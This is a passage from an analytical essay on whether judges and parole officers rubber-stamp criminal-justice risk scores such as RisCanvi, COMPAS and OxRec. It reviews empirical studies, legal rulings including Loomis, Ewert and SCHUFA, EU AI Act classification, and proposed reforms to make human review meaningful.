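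### What the better judges did

The 10% of judges who beat the tool overrode it about as often as the others did, so a court could not identify its best judges by counting overrides. Experience, political party and a law degree also made no clear difference to whether a judge beat the tool, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to do so.

The better and weaker judges treated the facts the tool used in much the same way, but weighed the rest of the file differently. The weaker judges held an out-of-state address or a missing telephone number against defendants, although neither predicted much. They were also more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people about whom a pretrial officer had noted a specific danger, even though those facts predicted trouble. They more often required money for release, while the better judges more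 often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

Angelova and colleagues also found that the weaker judges' bail release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points after they heard a case about an unrelated defendant's violent crime, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones also reported giving more weight to race.

These comparisons are less certain than the main result, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to assign each judge reliably to a group. But judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too, so luck alone does not explain the gap.

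Earlier research also found that judges were inconsistent. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount, Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2018 that bail judges released people with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk, partly because a minor current charge distracted them from a bad record. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their habits consistently. Using the same data, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic prediction errors. Letting an algorithm decide where judges made such errors improved the results, but whether it should make every decision depended on how one weighs jail against misconduct.

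### A good ranking with a harsh cut-off

The comparison at equal release rates tests how well a tool ranks people, but not where it sets the cutoff between release and jail. The cutoff matters more to a judge who reads "high" in a prisoner's file.

The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared a judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations, and the judge did better. Without the score, the judge demanded cash bail in about 25% of cases, while the tool recommended it in about 36%. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that always following the tool would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have reoffended, without clearly reducing the number of released people who did. Showing the judge the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

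Their answer depends on how bad each mistake is. If demanding bail needlessly is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then reoffends, the judge alone does better than the tool alone. Below that ratio the results are inconclusive, and the tool did not clearly do better at any ratio they tried. These interim results come from one county. They are compatible with the findings of Angelova and colleagues, because a tool can rank people better than most judges do and still recommend jail for too many of them.

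The case for following a tool is stronger when it recommends release. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that 15% of judges follow such recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% follow them more than 70% of the time. Judges who depart from the tool often give more weight than it does to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, previous job and area explain some of the variation, but about half of it is not explained by anything the researchers could observe about the judge.

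Judges who follow these recommendations most release more than three times as many people as those who follow them least, yet the two groups' defendants reoffend at the same rate. Racial gaps in detention are also narrower among judges who follow the tool more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the stricter judges could release more people without harming public safety. This is good evidence against overriding a low score, but it doesn't support refusing leave because of a high one.

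Similarly, *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice*, a study of a large county in the south-eastern United States, attributes the tool's failure to reduce detention largely to judges, who often replaced its recommendation with a harsher one, particularly for Black and Latino defendants.

### When parole officers raise the level

The main contrary evidence comes from Georgia, where parole officers decide how closely to supervise people after release. A tool scores each person from 1 to 10. Scores up to 5 call for standard supervision, 6 to 8 for high, and 9 or 10 for specialised. Officers can choose a different level.

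Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a cut-off. Officers had raised the level for 1,254 of them and lowered it for 941.

| Officer's decision | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|
| Followed the tool | 62% |
| Raised the level | 55% |
| Lowered the level | 63% |

Raising the supervision level was associated with a rearrest rate 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower, depending on which differences between the groups the researchers adjusted for. Lowering the level made no measurable difference. This suggests that officers added supervision where it helped and reduced it where it would have achieved little.

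The study's weak point is that officers chose whose level to raise. Assamidanov and Powell describe the assignment of officers to parolees as random, but their main calculation compares people by what the officer decided, which was not random. They argue that any bias should hide the benefit, since officers would raise the level for people they considered dangerous. But the people whose level officers raised were slightly older and had fewer past arrests for drug and property offences, though more for violence, which casts some doubt on this argument. An officer worried about a rare violent crime may pick someone who is unlikely to be arrested for anything else, and the study counts any new arrest. Powell is also an official of the department that employs the officers.

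Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, found a similar pattern among US federal probation officers but drew the opposite conclusion. Officers changed the tool's risk level for about 11% of 259,571 people under supervision, nearly always upwards. Within two years, police arrested 15% of the people whose level had been changed, compared with 19% of everyone in the study. The adjusted levels therefore predicted arrests less well than the original ones, and Cohen and colleagues treat this as evidence against overrides. Policy was partly responsible, because a rule about sexual offences accounted for 45% of the changes.

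If an officer raises someone's level and the person then stays out of trouble, the officer may have overestimated the risk, or the extra supervision may have worked. Cohen and colleagues' measure would count successful supervision as a bad forecast, while Assamidanov and Powell's would count an overestimate as a success unless their adjustments removed it. Neither study can fully separate these explanations, so the Georgia results are better evidence about supervision than about officers' skill at forecasting.

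A Georgia officer who raises the level still leaves the person at liberty. A sentence adjustment judge comes closest to this by granting leave with a condition, such as an electronic tag or a shorter stay, as Catalan prison staff sometimes propose. The study does not support overriding a low score by refusing leave.

### Would the result hold for prison leave?

The city that Angelova and colleagues studied built its tool for bail, tested it on its own defendants and updated it several times. Most judges did worse than this tool, but that does not mean they would do worse than Spain's outdated risk table, the faulty Dutch OxRec or Virginia's weak sentencing tool. Even a sound tool may be the wrong one for the decision. *Punishing Risk* (2018) calls the use of risk tools in sentencing "off-label" because their creators had warned that the tools were not designed for deciding whether to imprison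 someone or for how long. *Punishing Risk* is about sentencing, but the objection also applies when a judge uses a forecast of violence after release to decide whether a prisoner may spend a weekend at home.

A supporter of deference can answer that even if the old table predicts breaches of leave badly, Spanish judges might do worse unaided. Nobody has measured how accurately they predict breaches. On this view, it would be better to repair the tool before asking judges to overrule it.

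Researchers would struggle to repeat the bail study for prison leave. Each bail judge had about 610 cases on average and released about 500 people, of whom some 80 missed court or faced a new arrest. Spanish prisoners fail to return from leave so rarely that 500 leaves would produce about two failures, which is too few to rank judges by or for judges to learn much from. The method also needs several judges with similar cases, so it can't be used where one judge handles every request from a prison. Parole would be easier to study, since reoffending after release is much more common than failing to return from leave.

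Prison leave also has a purpose that bail lacks. The bail judges could by law consider only the risk of misconduct, whereas leave is meant to help a prisoner return to ordinary life, and no risk score measures how much good it will do. Suppose a judge grants leave when

benefit of leave > probability of failure × harm of failure,

and puts the harm of a failure at 100 units.

| | Benefit | Probability of failure | Expected harm | Decision |
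|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner A, with years left to serve | 0.5 | 1% | 1 | Refuse |
| Prisoner B, due for release in four months and without a home | 5 | 3% | 3 | Grant |

Under the bail study's measure, releasing the riskier of the two was a mistake, even though the judge estimated both risks correctly and had a good reason to prefer B. Angelova and colleagues accept that their test is hard to apply at later stages of criminal justice, where judges may pursue several aims.

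However, a judge can weigh rehabilitation without forecasting risk, by taking the 1% and the 3% from a tool and deciding only how much each leave is worth. Otherwise, judges could use "rehabilitation" to excuse any bad guess about risk. This division of labour is attractive, but it needs a tool that gives a realistic probability of failure for each leave, and neither Spain's table nor RisCanvi does that.

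### Is a prisoner owed an individual judgement?

Even if a tool forecast better than every judge, a prisoner might still be entitled to have someone judge the individual case. This entitlement does not depend on judges being more accurate, so comparing error rates cannot settle whether prisoners have it. If a score wrongly counts a drug problem, telling the prisoner that the tool is right more often than judges does not address the mistake. Somebody has to check the record, correct it and explain the result to the prisoner.

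The best reply is that judges also generalise from earlier cases, and do so less consistently than a tool. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%, although they saw similar people. A defendant who came before a strict judge received individual attention but had a lower chance of release, for reasons unrelated to the defendant. If many judges' overrides are no better than random, individual judgement can leave a defendant's release to chance.

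That is a serious objection to frequent overrides, but it does not justify leaving the file unread. The bail study measured what happened when judges departed from the tool. It did not compare judges who read the file with judges who didn't. A judge can check the answers behind the score, listen to the prisoner and still conclude that a good impression is too weak a reason to depart from the score. Such a judge will agree with the tool nearly every time without rubber-stamping it, and will also find scores based on false entries, where a departure is easiest to defend.

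## When does the law treat reliance on a score as a failure to judge?

The law usually allows decision-makers to consider a risk score but not to let it determine the outcome. Versions of this rule exist in Spanish prison law, American case law and EU data protection law. Louisiana's parole law is an exception because prisoners can be excluded automatically based on a score. The rule is hard to enforce because a judge signs every ruling and has therefore formally decided the case, even if nobody reviewed it. Lawyers therefore have to look for other signs of failure, mainly in the judge's written reasons and in how the authorities built and checked the tool.

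### The word "exclusively"

Under article 6.1 of Spain's Prison Regulation (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Reglamento Penitenciario*, 1996), the prison administration may not base a decision that involves assessing a prisoner's behaviour solely on automated data processing that yields a profile of the prisoner.

The word "exclusively" makes the rule easy to satisfy. If a treatment board refuses leave because the risk table shows 95%, and adds that the prisoner has years left to serve, it has given two grounds and so has not relied exclusively on the table. Seven months after the Regulation took effect, the administration told boards to give the table great weight, apparently seeing no conflict with the rule.

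Article 6.1 also mentions only decisions by the administration. A judge who only copied the score would not breach it, but the ruling could still fail for lack of reasons, as one of the Catalan appeal judges said of a refusal based only on RisCanvi.

Other parts of the Regulation may help a prisoner more. Article 9 lets prisoners ask the administration to correct inaccurate or incomplete data about them. The administration must report any correction to the prisoner within two months, and also to anyone who has received the wrong data, which can include a court. A prisoner can use this right to correct a false entry about drugs, but only after learning that the entry exists.

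Article 4 forbids discrimination on grounds of nationality, and the factor with the most weight in Spain's risk table is being a foreigner with few or no ties to the country. Ties cannot fully explain this factor, because a Spaniard with no home or family scores zero on it. The administration could still argue that the factor concerns ties, since foreigners who have been legally settled in Spain for five years score the same as Spaniards.

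### Loomis and the other reasons

The best-known American ruling on risk scores is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The sentencing judge's file included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that New York's prison department also uses. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

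Loomis argued that he could not check the score because the company keeps its weights secret, that the score describes a group and not him, and that the tool improperly takes gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the score. Checking them would help a defendant whose file lists too many arrests, but it would not reveal a bad weight or a software fault. For example, a Dutch prisoner who checked every answer in OxRec would not have found the swapped formulas.

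The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that contains a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

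- the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the tool weighs the factors;
- the score can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- the tool compares people with a national sample, nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
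- the developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not design it for sentencing.

The court expected these warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give the score, which researchers have since tested.

The restrictions are difficult to reconcile because a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone, but may use it to help assess whether that person can be supervised safely in the community. When the choice is between probation and prison, these are nearly the same question. The judge in Loomis's case cited the score when ruling out probation, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence because the judge had given other reasons. At a later hearing, the judge said that the score had only corroborated those reasons and that the sentence would have been the same without it. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would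 not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

This makes rubber-stamping easy to conceal, even from oneself. A judge who starts from the score and then finds two supporting facts in the file can write the same ruling as a judge who starts from the facts. An appeal court also cannot test the claim that the score made no difference. In a bail study in Dane County, also in Wisconsin, researchers could measure a score's influence only by comparing hundreds of cases.

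The *Loomis* ruling would protect a prisoner seeking leave or parole even less. Loomis did not challenge the use of COMPAS outside sentencing, and the court observed that the safeguards of a sentencing hearing may not apply to many routine prison decisions. The court also relied on *Malenchik v. State*, a 2010 Indiana ruling that allows courts to use risk scores in "formulating the manner in which a sentence is to be served", which is close to what a sentence adjustment judge does.

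### A tool that nobody had checked

A prisoner can also challenge the tool rather than the judge's reasoning. Jeffrey Ewert, an Indigenous (Métis) man serving two life sentences in Canada, objected to five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had tested them mainly on people who were not Indigenous.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges found that the Correctional Service of Canada had broken the law. A statute required it to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners was as accurate as possible. The service had known for years of concerns that its risk assessment tools might be culturally biased. It could have commissioned research, but it kept using the tools without doing so.

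The two dissenting judges thought the statute only required accurate records, so the service had to write down Ewert's test scores correctly but did not have to check that the tests worked. The majority held that a score is itself information about the prisoner, and that the service found such tools useful because researchers can validate them. The majority's view is more convincing, since a misleading score does just as much harm when staff copy it correctly.

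Ewert lost his constitutional claims because they required evidence he did not have. His statutory claim only required him to show that the service had not done its checks. For the constitutional claims, he had to show that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the government's aim, or that the tools led to worse treatment by overestimating those prisoners' risk. The service had never done the research that might have supplied this evidence.

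According to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language *Case in Brief* (2018), prison authorities must show that the tools work for Indigenous prisoners. Ewert himself won only a declaration, which states that an authority broke the law but does not cancel the decisions it made with the tools. Matychuk notes in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that the scores can affect security classification, parole hearings and escorted absences from prison.

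The EU's data protection directive for criminal justice also requires authorities to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. A Spanish prisoner could argue that this duty covers the outdated risk table. European courts could apply it to a whole tool, as the Canadian majority did, or only to the facts that staff enter.

### When the score itself is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not cover authorities when they prosecute crimes or carry out sentences. The criminal justice directive (2016/680) does, and its article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that harm a person's legal position or significantly affect the person. A national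 law can authorise exceptions, but it must at least give the person a right to human intervention.

"Solely" creates the same problem as Spain's "exclusively". In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice avoided this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had given a loan applicant a poor score, and the bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would deny having decided anything and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

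Prisoners face a similar gap because the prison produces the score but the judge makes the decision, often without being able to explain how the prison arrived at the score. If the SCHUFA reasoning applied, a prisoner could challenge the prison's scoring without proving what the judge was thinking, but there are several obstacles to applying it.

The Court was interpreting the GDPR in a dispute about a private contract, and it did not decide whether the directive works in the same way. SCHUFA's calculation was also automatic, whereas Catalan staff rate each RisCanvi item and can change the result. The prison could therefore deny that the processing was solely automated, even if staff rushed their part.

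The prisoner would also have to show that judges draw strongly on the score. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The evidence about judges is weaker because the Spanish appeal rulings that cite the risk table are a selective sample. Data protection authorities also cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a complaint to them could challenge the prison's scoring but not the judge's ruling.

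The SCHUFA reasoning would fit a European version of Louisiana's law much better, because under that law a moderate score settles the case before any board considers it. The reasoning probably does not apply to a judge who hears the prisoner's arguments and answers them. The hard cases are those in between, where a judge is free to depart from the score but hardly ever does.

### Is a fixed formula AI?

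The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if law enforcement authorities use them to assess the risk of reoffending. The Act counts bodies that carry out sentences as law enforcement authorities. High-risk systems must meet requirements for data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, among other things.

The Act also bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling the person. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid considered that OxRec fits this description at first sight but is not banned, because the probation officer's final assessment does not rest on profiling alone. If officers simply copied OxRec's risk level, its use could therefore become a prohibited practice. The inspectorate did not specify how much copying would make it one.

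All of this applies only if the tool is an AI system, and the Dutch probation service argues that OxRec is not one because it does not keep learning while in use. The inspectorate replied that under the Act's definition a system "may" adapt after its launch but does not have to. The more important test is whether the system infers how to produce its output from the data it receives. The inspectorate considers that OxRec meets this test because a computer derived its weights from the records of Swedish prisoners whose later offences were known.

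Bijlsma and colleagues find this plausible but less certain than the inspectorate does. They examine two reasons why OxRec might fall outside the Act:

- European Commission guidelines exclude very simple predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. OxRec combines many factors, so no such rule of thumb could replace it.
- In a Cox regression like OxRec, people choose the factors and how they combine, and the computer only estimates the weights. A neural network can also discover combinations that nobody specified. However, some spam filters estimate weights within a fixed structure too, and computer scientists usually call them machine learning.

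They conclude that the boundary between statistics and machine learning depends partly on who uses the method and for what. OxRec is meant to predict, so it fits the Act's wording fairly well. But the inspectorate relied on the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, and a court could require more than the estimation of weights.

The boundary looks even less secure for points tables. The inspectorate decided that STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, the tools for sexual offences, are not AI because people devised their rules. Yet the inspectorate itself says the tools' developers worked out which factors were most closely associated with reoffending and then gave them fixed points. Bijlsma and colleagues think the exemption for rules written by people was probably meant for simple operations, such as filtering a customer database. They also note that a tool staff can fill in on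 paper may fall outside the Act because it does not run on a machine.

Under the inspectorate's test, RisCanvi would, oddly, be an AI system when it predicts general reoffending and breach, but an ordinary points table when it predicts the other three outcomes, including violent reoffending, which may matter most to a judge. This is because logistic regression produced the weights for the first two outcomes and experts chose the weights for the others. Spain's risk table also takes its weights from a statistical analysis, so it could count as AI when a computer calculates the result but not when staff work it out by hand, even though the judge would read the same percentage.

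Bijlsma and colleagues warn that a broad definition could turn the AI Act into a law on statistics, covering ordinary methods in education, finance and medicine. A narrow one could remove protection from an area that the Act expressly calls high-risk. The Court of Justice will eventually have to decide how broad the definition should be.

It is also uncertain when the requirements for high-risk systems will apply. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as reoffending tools, to December 2027 at the latest. The political dispute over simplifying the Act continued into 2026. Public authorities have longer to comply for systems already in use. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid put OxRec's deadline for most requirements at 2 August 2030, though the 2026 amendments may have changed that date. The deadline could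 also come sooner if the probation service changes OxRec's design significantly before bringing it back. In the inspectorate's view, the duty to train staff to use AI responsibly already applied.

### What makes human intervention meaningful?

Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted for the GDPR in 2018, human review of an automated result must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data, so a signature alone does not satisfy the law.

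Article 14 of the AI Act also requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain alert to automation bias and decide not to follow its output. This probably helps prison and probation staff more than judges, because staff operate the system, while judges only read its result in a report.

In its 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention, the Dutch data protection authority warned that people often overestimate how well algorithms perform, even when the algorithms make mistakes. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid named the guidance among the standards the probation service must meet. Officers were free to depart from OxRec, but the inspectorate still saw risks to meaningful intervention in how the service had trained them.

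By the same standard, a sentence adjustment judge can fall short despite having full power to depart from the score. For example, a judge who receives five letter ratings from RisCanvi with no explanation lacks the information to disagree sensibly.

The power to depart from a score may also be limited to one direction. Spanish police officers who use VioGén, the tool for domestic violence cases, may raise its risk level but not lower it, according to a 2022 audit that Martínez Cristóbal cites. They changed about 5% of the results. Such a rule can protect victims when a score is too low, but it doesn't protect the suspect when a score is too high.

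Martínez Cristóbal argues that article 14 is written for an official with the time to read every file, the skill to interpret the model and the backing to contradict an expensive system. That fairly describes what meaningful review requires. But he goes too far when he claims to have established that the oversight duty is ineffective in practice. On the inspectorate's reading of the deadlines, the duty does not yet bind a system as old as RisCanvi. In his conclusion he is more careful and describes only a risk that oversight will be ineffective.

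The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, adopted a recommendation in October 2024 on the use of AI by prison and probation services. FAIR-PReSONS's *Socio-technical AI and the Reform of Recidivism Prediction*, from a project building a tool for judges to predict reoffending, lists transparency, traceability, equality and non-discrimination among the recommendation's main themes. A prisoner's lawyer could cite the recommendation to argue for a stricter reading of a vague national rule, but it is not binding, so it would not be enough to overturn a refusal.

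### What a prisoner would have to prove

Suppose a judge refuses leave because the prisoner has a 95% result, committed a serious crime and has four years left to serve. The prisoner suspects that the judge looked only at the percentage.

The prisoner would first need evidence that the percentage decided the case, but the ruling also lists two other grounds. In Wisconsin, a defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge actually relied on an improper factor. Loomis failed to meet this standard on gender, even though the judge used COMPAS, which took gender into account. Even if the prisoner shows that the score is wrong, the appeal court can decide that the crime and the remaining sentence justify the refusal.

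Proving that the score is wrong is also difficult. The prisoner needs the answers used to calculate it, and in Spain prisoners may not see the board's report when they first complain to the judge. If the weights are secret, as with COMPAS, even a lawyer with all the answers cannot recalculate the score.

A judge's record over many cases might reveal more than a single ruling. Wisconsin's corrections department, in guidance quoted by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, predicts that staff will disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases. If a judge had an independent 10% chance of disagreeing each time, the chance of 30 agreements in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A long unbroken run would therefore be a reason to look more closely. But staff may have corrected the worst scores before they reached the judge, and an appeal concerns only one ruling, while the run would not show which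 of the 30 lacked a proper review.

A prisoner's best chance on appeal is usually a flaw in the ruling itself, such as ignoring clean drug tests or counting foreign nationality twice, because the appeal court can see it without guessing what the judge was thinking.

Failures by the authority that runs the tool also leave evidence. The inspectorate considered privacy assessments compulsory for the Dutch probation service's four risk tools, but the service had not carried them out. It also used neighbourhood and income in OxRec, which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treats as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. The institute accepts such factors only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve the tool. The service had never tested whether they do. Its main defence was that the neighbourhood score barely changes the result, which makes a substantial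 improvement unlikely.

These failures are much easier to prove than a judge's inattention. But a prisoner who proves them must still persuade a court that they affected the decision to refuse leave. There may not be time to do so, because a request for leave may concern a weekend next month and Ewert's litigation lasted 18 years.

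## Which reforms have been proposed, and which have been tested?

Researchers have tested very few of the proposed reforms, and almost none on judges. The most direct test was of the written warnings that Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires alongside COMPAS scores. In an experiment with laypeople, the warnings did not change decisions. Clearer files, reasons for every decision and regular audits are plausible, but nobody has measured whether they make judges less likely to rubber-stamp a risk level.

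### A file that a judge could check

Dribia Data Research, which audited RisCanvi, proposed that the program show which answers raised the risk in each assessment and by how much. The auditors demonstrated this on a new model of their own, with a chart that starts from the average prisoner and shows how each answer moves the result up or down. RisCanvi's points scales need no special method for this, because their weights already show how much each answer counts. The auditors expected that staff who could see the main factors would decide on good grounds whether they agreed with the risk level. They did not test this, and they knew the program's screens only from interviews and a demonstration.

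Garrett and Monahan also want tools to be public and their results to be understandable to decision-makers. They worry that American judges ignore risk information or use it inconsistently, so their aim is partly the opposite of preventing rubber-stamping. But a judge who understands a score is better able both to follow it and to reject it.

The likely side effect is manipulation, because staff who know that a drug problem adds three points also know which answer to change. Some validators in Catalonia and pretrial officers in Virginia already adjust answers to get the risk level they want. A program that recorded every answer changed after the result first appeared would make this visible.

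Overall accuracy is the most obvious figure for showing judges how often a tool errs, but it is misleading. Catalan officials put RisCanvi's success at 75–80%, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). If "success" means the share of correct predictions, a useless tool can score higher. Breaches follow only about 0.5% of assessments, so, as Dribia Data Research pointed out, a program that rated everyone low would be right 99.5% of the time. For violent reoffending, RisCanvi's complete version was right in 85% of cases, counting only a high level as a prediction of reoffending. Rating everyone low would have been right in about 93% of cases but would have identified no reoffenders. The reoffending rate among prisoners at the same risk level is more useful to a judge.

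Staff could also correct a risk level they reject, as Catalan officials and prosecutors want, or leave it in the file and explain why they reject it. If only disagreement required an explanation, though, staff would save time by agreeing, as they do under Spain's rules on the risk table. The team should therefore write a one-sentence explanation whether or not it agrees, although this could become a stock phrase.

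Researchers could easily test this reform by giving judges invented files with the same high risk level and the same proposal for leave, and adding the team's explanation, good or bad, to half of them. If judges granted leave equally often with a good explanation, a bad one or none, the reform would have failed.

Prisoners and their lawyers could also receive the answers and the score. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, the outside audit of RisCanvi, found that prisoners lacked legal support and did not know their own risk level, so they could not take a meaningful part in the process. Dribia Data Research wanted the government to publish the code, partly so that prisoners who asked could get an explanation. Prisoners can spot factual errors, such as a conviction that belongs to somebody else or a drug problem that ended years ago, but they will rarely notice when the tool gives a factor the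 wrong weight.

Disclosure could also make prisoners less candid. A prisoner who learns that admitting to drug use adds points may stop admitting it, and then miss treatment. Some answers may come from a relative or a victim who spoke in confidence. The prison could show the answer and its points but withhold the source's name, although a prisoner with a small family may still work out who it was.

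### The test of the Wisconsin warnings

The warnings that followed the *Loomis* case assume that a judge who knows a tool's weaknesses will give its score less weight. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested this assumption on 878 Americans who had served on juries but were not judges. The participants made bail decisions in 50 past cases, and the researchers knew which defendants had reoffended within two years.

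The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not their bail decisions, according to the summary published by Max Planck Law. Participants also got no better at identifying the people who reoffended.

The researchers then varied the set-up to see whether something else was blocking the effect.

| Change to the experiment | Result |
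|---|---|
| Warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
| Added information about the tool's low accuracy | Essentially the same |
| No first decision before seeing the prediction | Warnings still did not affect bail decisions |
| More cases of violent crime | No change |
| Feedback on outcomes and payment for correct answers | Small effect, weak statistically |
| Feedback and payment, plus strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less |

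The warning made people less willing to follow the advice when it was closer to the truth, so the last result is not the success it appears to be. The warning produced distrust without helping anyone tell a good prediction from a bad one.

The general warning probably made no difference because it applies to every score and doesn't help the reader judge whether a particular one is wrong. Information about low accuracy made no difference either, so simply printing an error rate beside the risk level may not help. Professional judges might respond differently, because they see many similar cases and have to defend their decisions. But courts have no experimental support for relying on a standard paragraph to prevent rubber-stamping. They would do better to give the judge information specific to the case, such as which answer added the most points to the score.

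### View first, score second

Judges could write down a provisional decision before they see the score. This would reduce anchoring and let researchers count how often judges changed their minds after seeing the score, which agreement rates do not show. The Dutch experience with OxRec showed that instructing judges to do this is not enough, so the court would have to withhold the score until the judge had recorded a decision. Until then, it would also have to redact the prosecutor's opinion, which often quotes the score.

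The experiments provide little evidence on whether it helps to have judges decide before they see the prediction. Engel and Grgić-Hlača's participants normally did so, and warnings failed with or without that step, but this doesn't show whether the step itself helps. A small comparison in the Catalan experiment by Portela and colleagues suggested that people put less effort into a first estimate when they know they will see the model's afterwards. A judge with 40 files might similarly write "probably refuse" without much thought and go straight to the prediction.

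One remedy would be to withhold the score in a random share of cases, as the bail trial in Dane County did. Judges could then never count on having a score, and the court would learn how much difference it makes. Some prisoners would object that chance had decided what the judge knew about them. That objection is weaker where nobody has shown that the score improves decisions.

Somebody who has committed to a view in writing may also defend it against an accurate score. The prison specialists in Portela and colleagues' experiment often revised their provisional estimates, so writing down a view does not always make people stubborn. But those estimates were anonymous, and nobody was going to read them in an appeal.

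### Reasons and questions

If judges had to give specific reasons for following a score as well as for departing from it, agreeing would no longer be quicker. The obvious objection is the extra work, and a federal appeals court accepted that objection in a case about cash bail in Harris County, Texas. Garrett and Monahan report that judges there departed from pretrial staff's recommendations to release people as much as 66% of the time. The court agreed that the county's bail system was arbitrary in practice, but refused to make judges explain each detention in writing, which would have required the county "to produce 50,000 written opinions per year".

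Leave decisions are fewer and slower than bail decisions, and Spanish judges already have to give reasons for them, so the extra work would be in making those reasons specific. No study has isolated the effect of requiring specific reasons, and a judge can satisfy the requirement, as in Wisconsin, by citing other facts that support the same conclusion as the score. A better rule would require the judge to name the strongest fact against the decision and respond to it. That would be difficult for a judge who had not opened the file, unless the report already listed the arguments on both sides for the judge to copy.

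One Catalan appeal judge wanted to treat a RisCanvi result as expert evidence, which would require someone who understands the result to be available to explain it. In a related complaint about American law, Garrett and Monahan write that regulations in other fields set the criteria for assessing a risk, how experts review the assessment and how courts review the outcome, but criminal justice has no comparable rules for its tools.

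Calling an expert for every weekend leave would be excessive, and many prisoners have no lawyer at the first stage to question the expert. Instead, a court could examine the tool once, with experts from both sides, and decide what its risk levels mean and which groups it suits. Individual cases would then cover only the answers entered for that prisoner and anything the tool leaves out. However, a mistake in the general ruling would affect everyone until another court reopened it.

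### Counting overrides and planting errors

Publishing override rates is the easiest way to check for rubber-stamping across cases. Gemma Galdon Clavell, head of the auditing company Eticas, complained to Euronews that nobody measures what people do with RisCanvi's suggestions (Desmarais, *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*). The only public figures are officials' estimates that staff change 1% to 5% of results.

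A published override rate easily becomes a target, as the 15% limit did for Virginia's pretrial officers. It also does not show which judges decide well, since better and worse bail judges overrode their algorithm about equally often. Separate rates for high and low risk levels would be more informative, as would rates for cases in which the prison's proposal and the score conflict. If a court's judges reject 30% of low risk levels and 2% of high ones, the difference is worth explaining even if the overall rate looks reasonable.

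A court could test review more directly by planting errors in closed cases. It would alter the score or one answer, leave the contradicting evidence in the file, and see whether the judge noticed. The wrong scores at the American child-welfare hotline were an accident, and deliberately planting errors in live cases would put real people at risk.

Suppose a court's judges receive 20 altered files in total. If they have an even chance of catching each error, they will catch about 10, though anything from 6 to 14 could easily happen by chance. A court that caught only one or two would have a problem. Three files per judge would be far too few to assess any single judge. Judges who know about the test will also read more carefully than usual, so it measures what they can notice when they make an effort. That result is still useful, because if they miss the errors even then, the file is probably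 the problem.

The First Step Act, a 2018 US law on federal prisons, provides for regular audits of the staff who assess prisoners, including whether different assessors reach the same result. It also orders an audit every two years of how the prisons are using the assessment. Neither audit covers judges, but both could catch mistakes before they reach a judge.

### The two audits of RisCanvi

Two audits of RisCanvi came out in 2024. Dribia Data Research carried out the first for the Catalan government in late 2022 and 2023. Eticas carried out the second from outside, with the human rights group Irídia.

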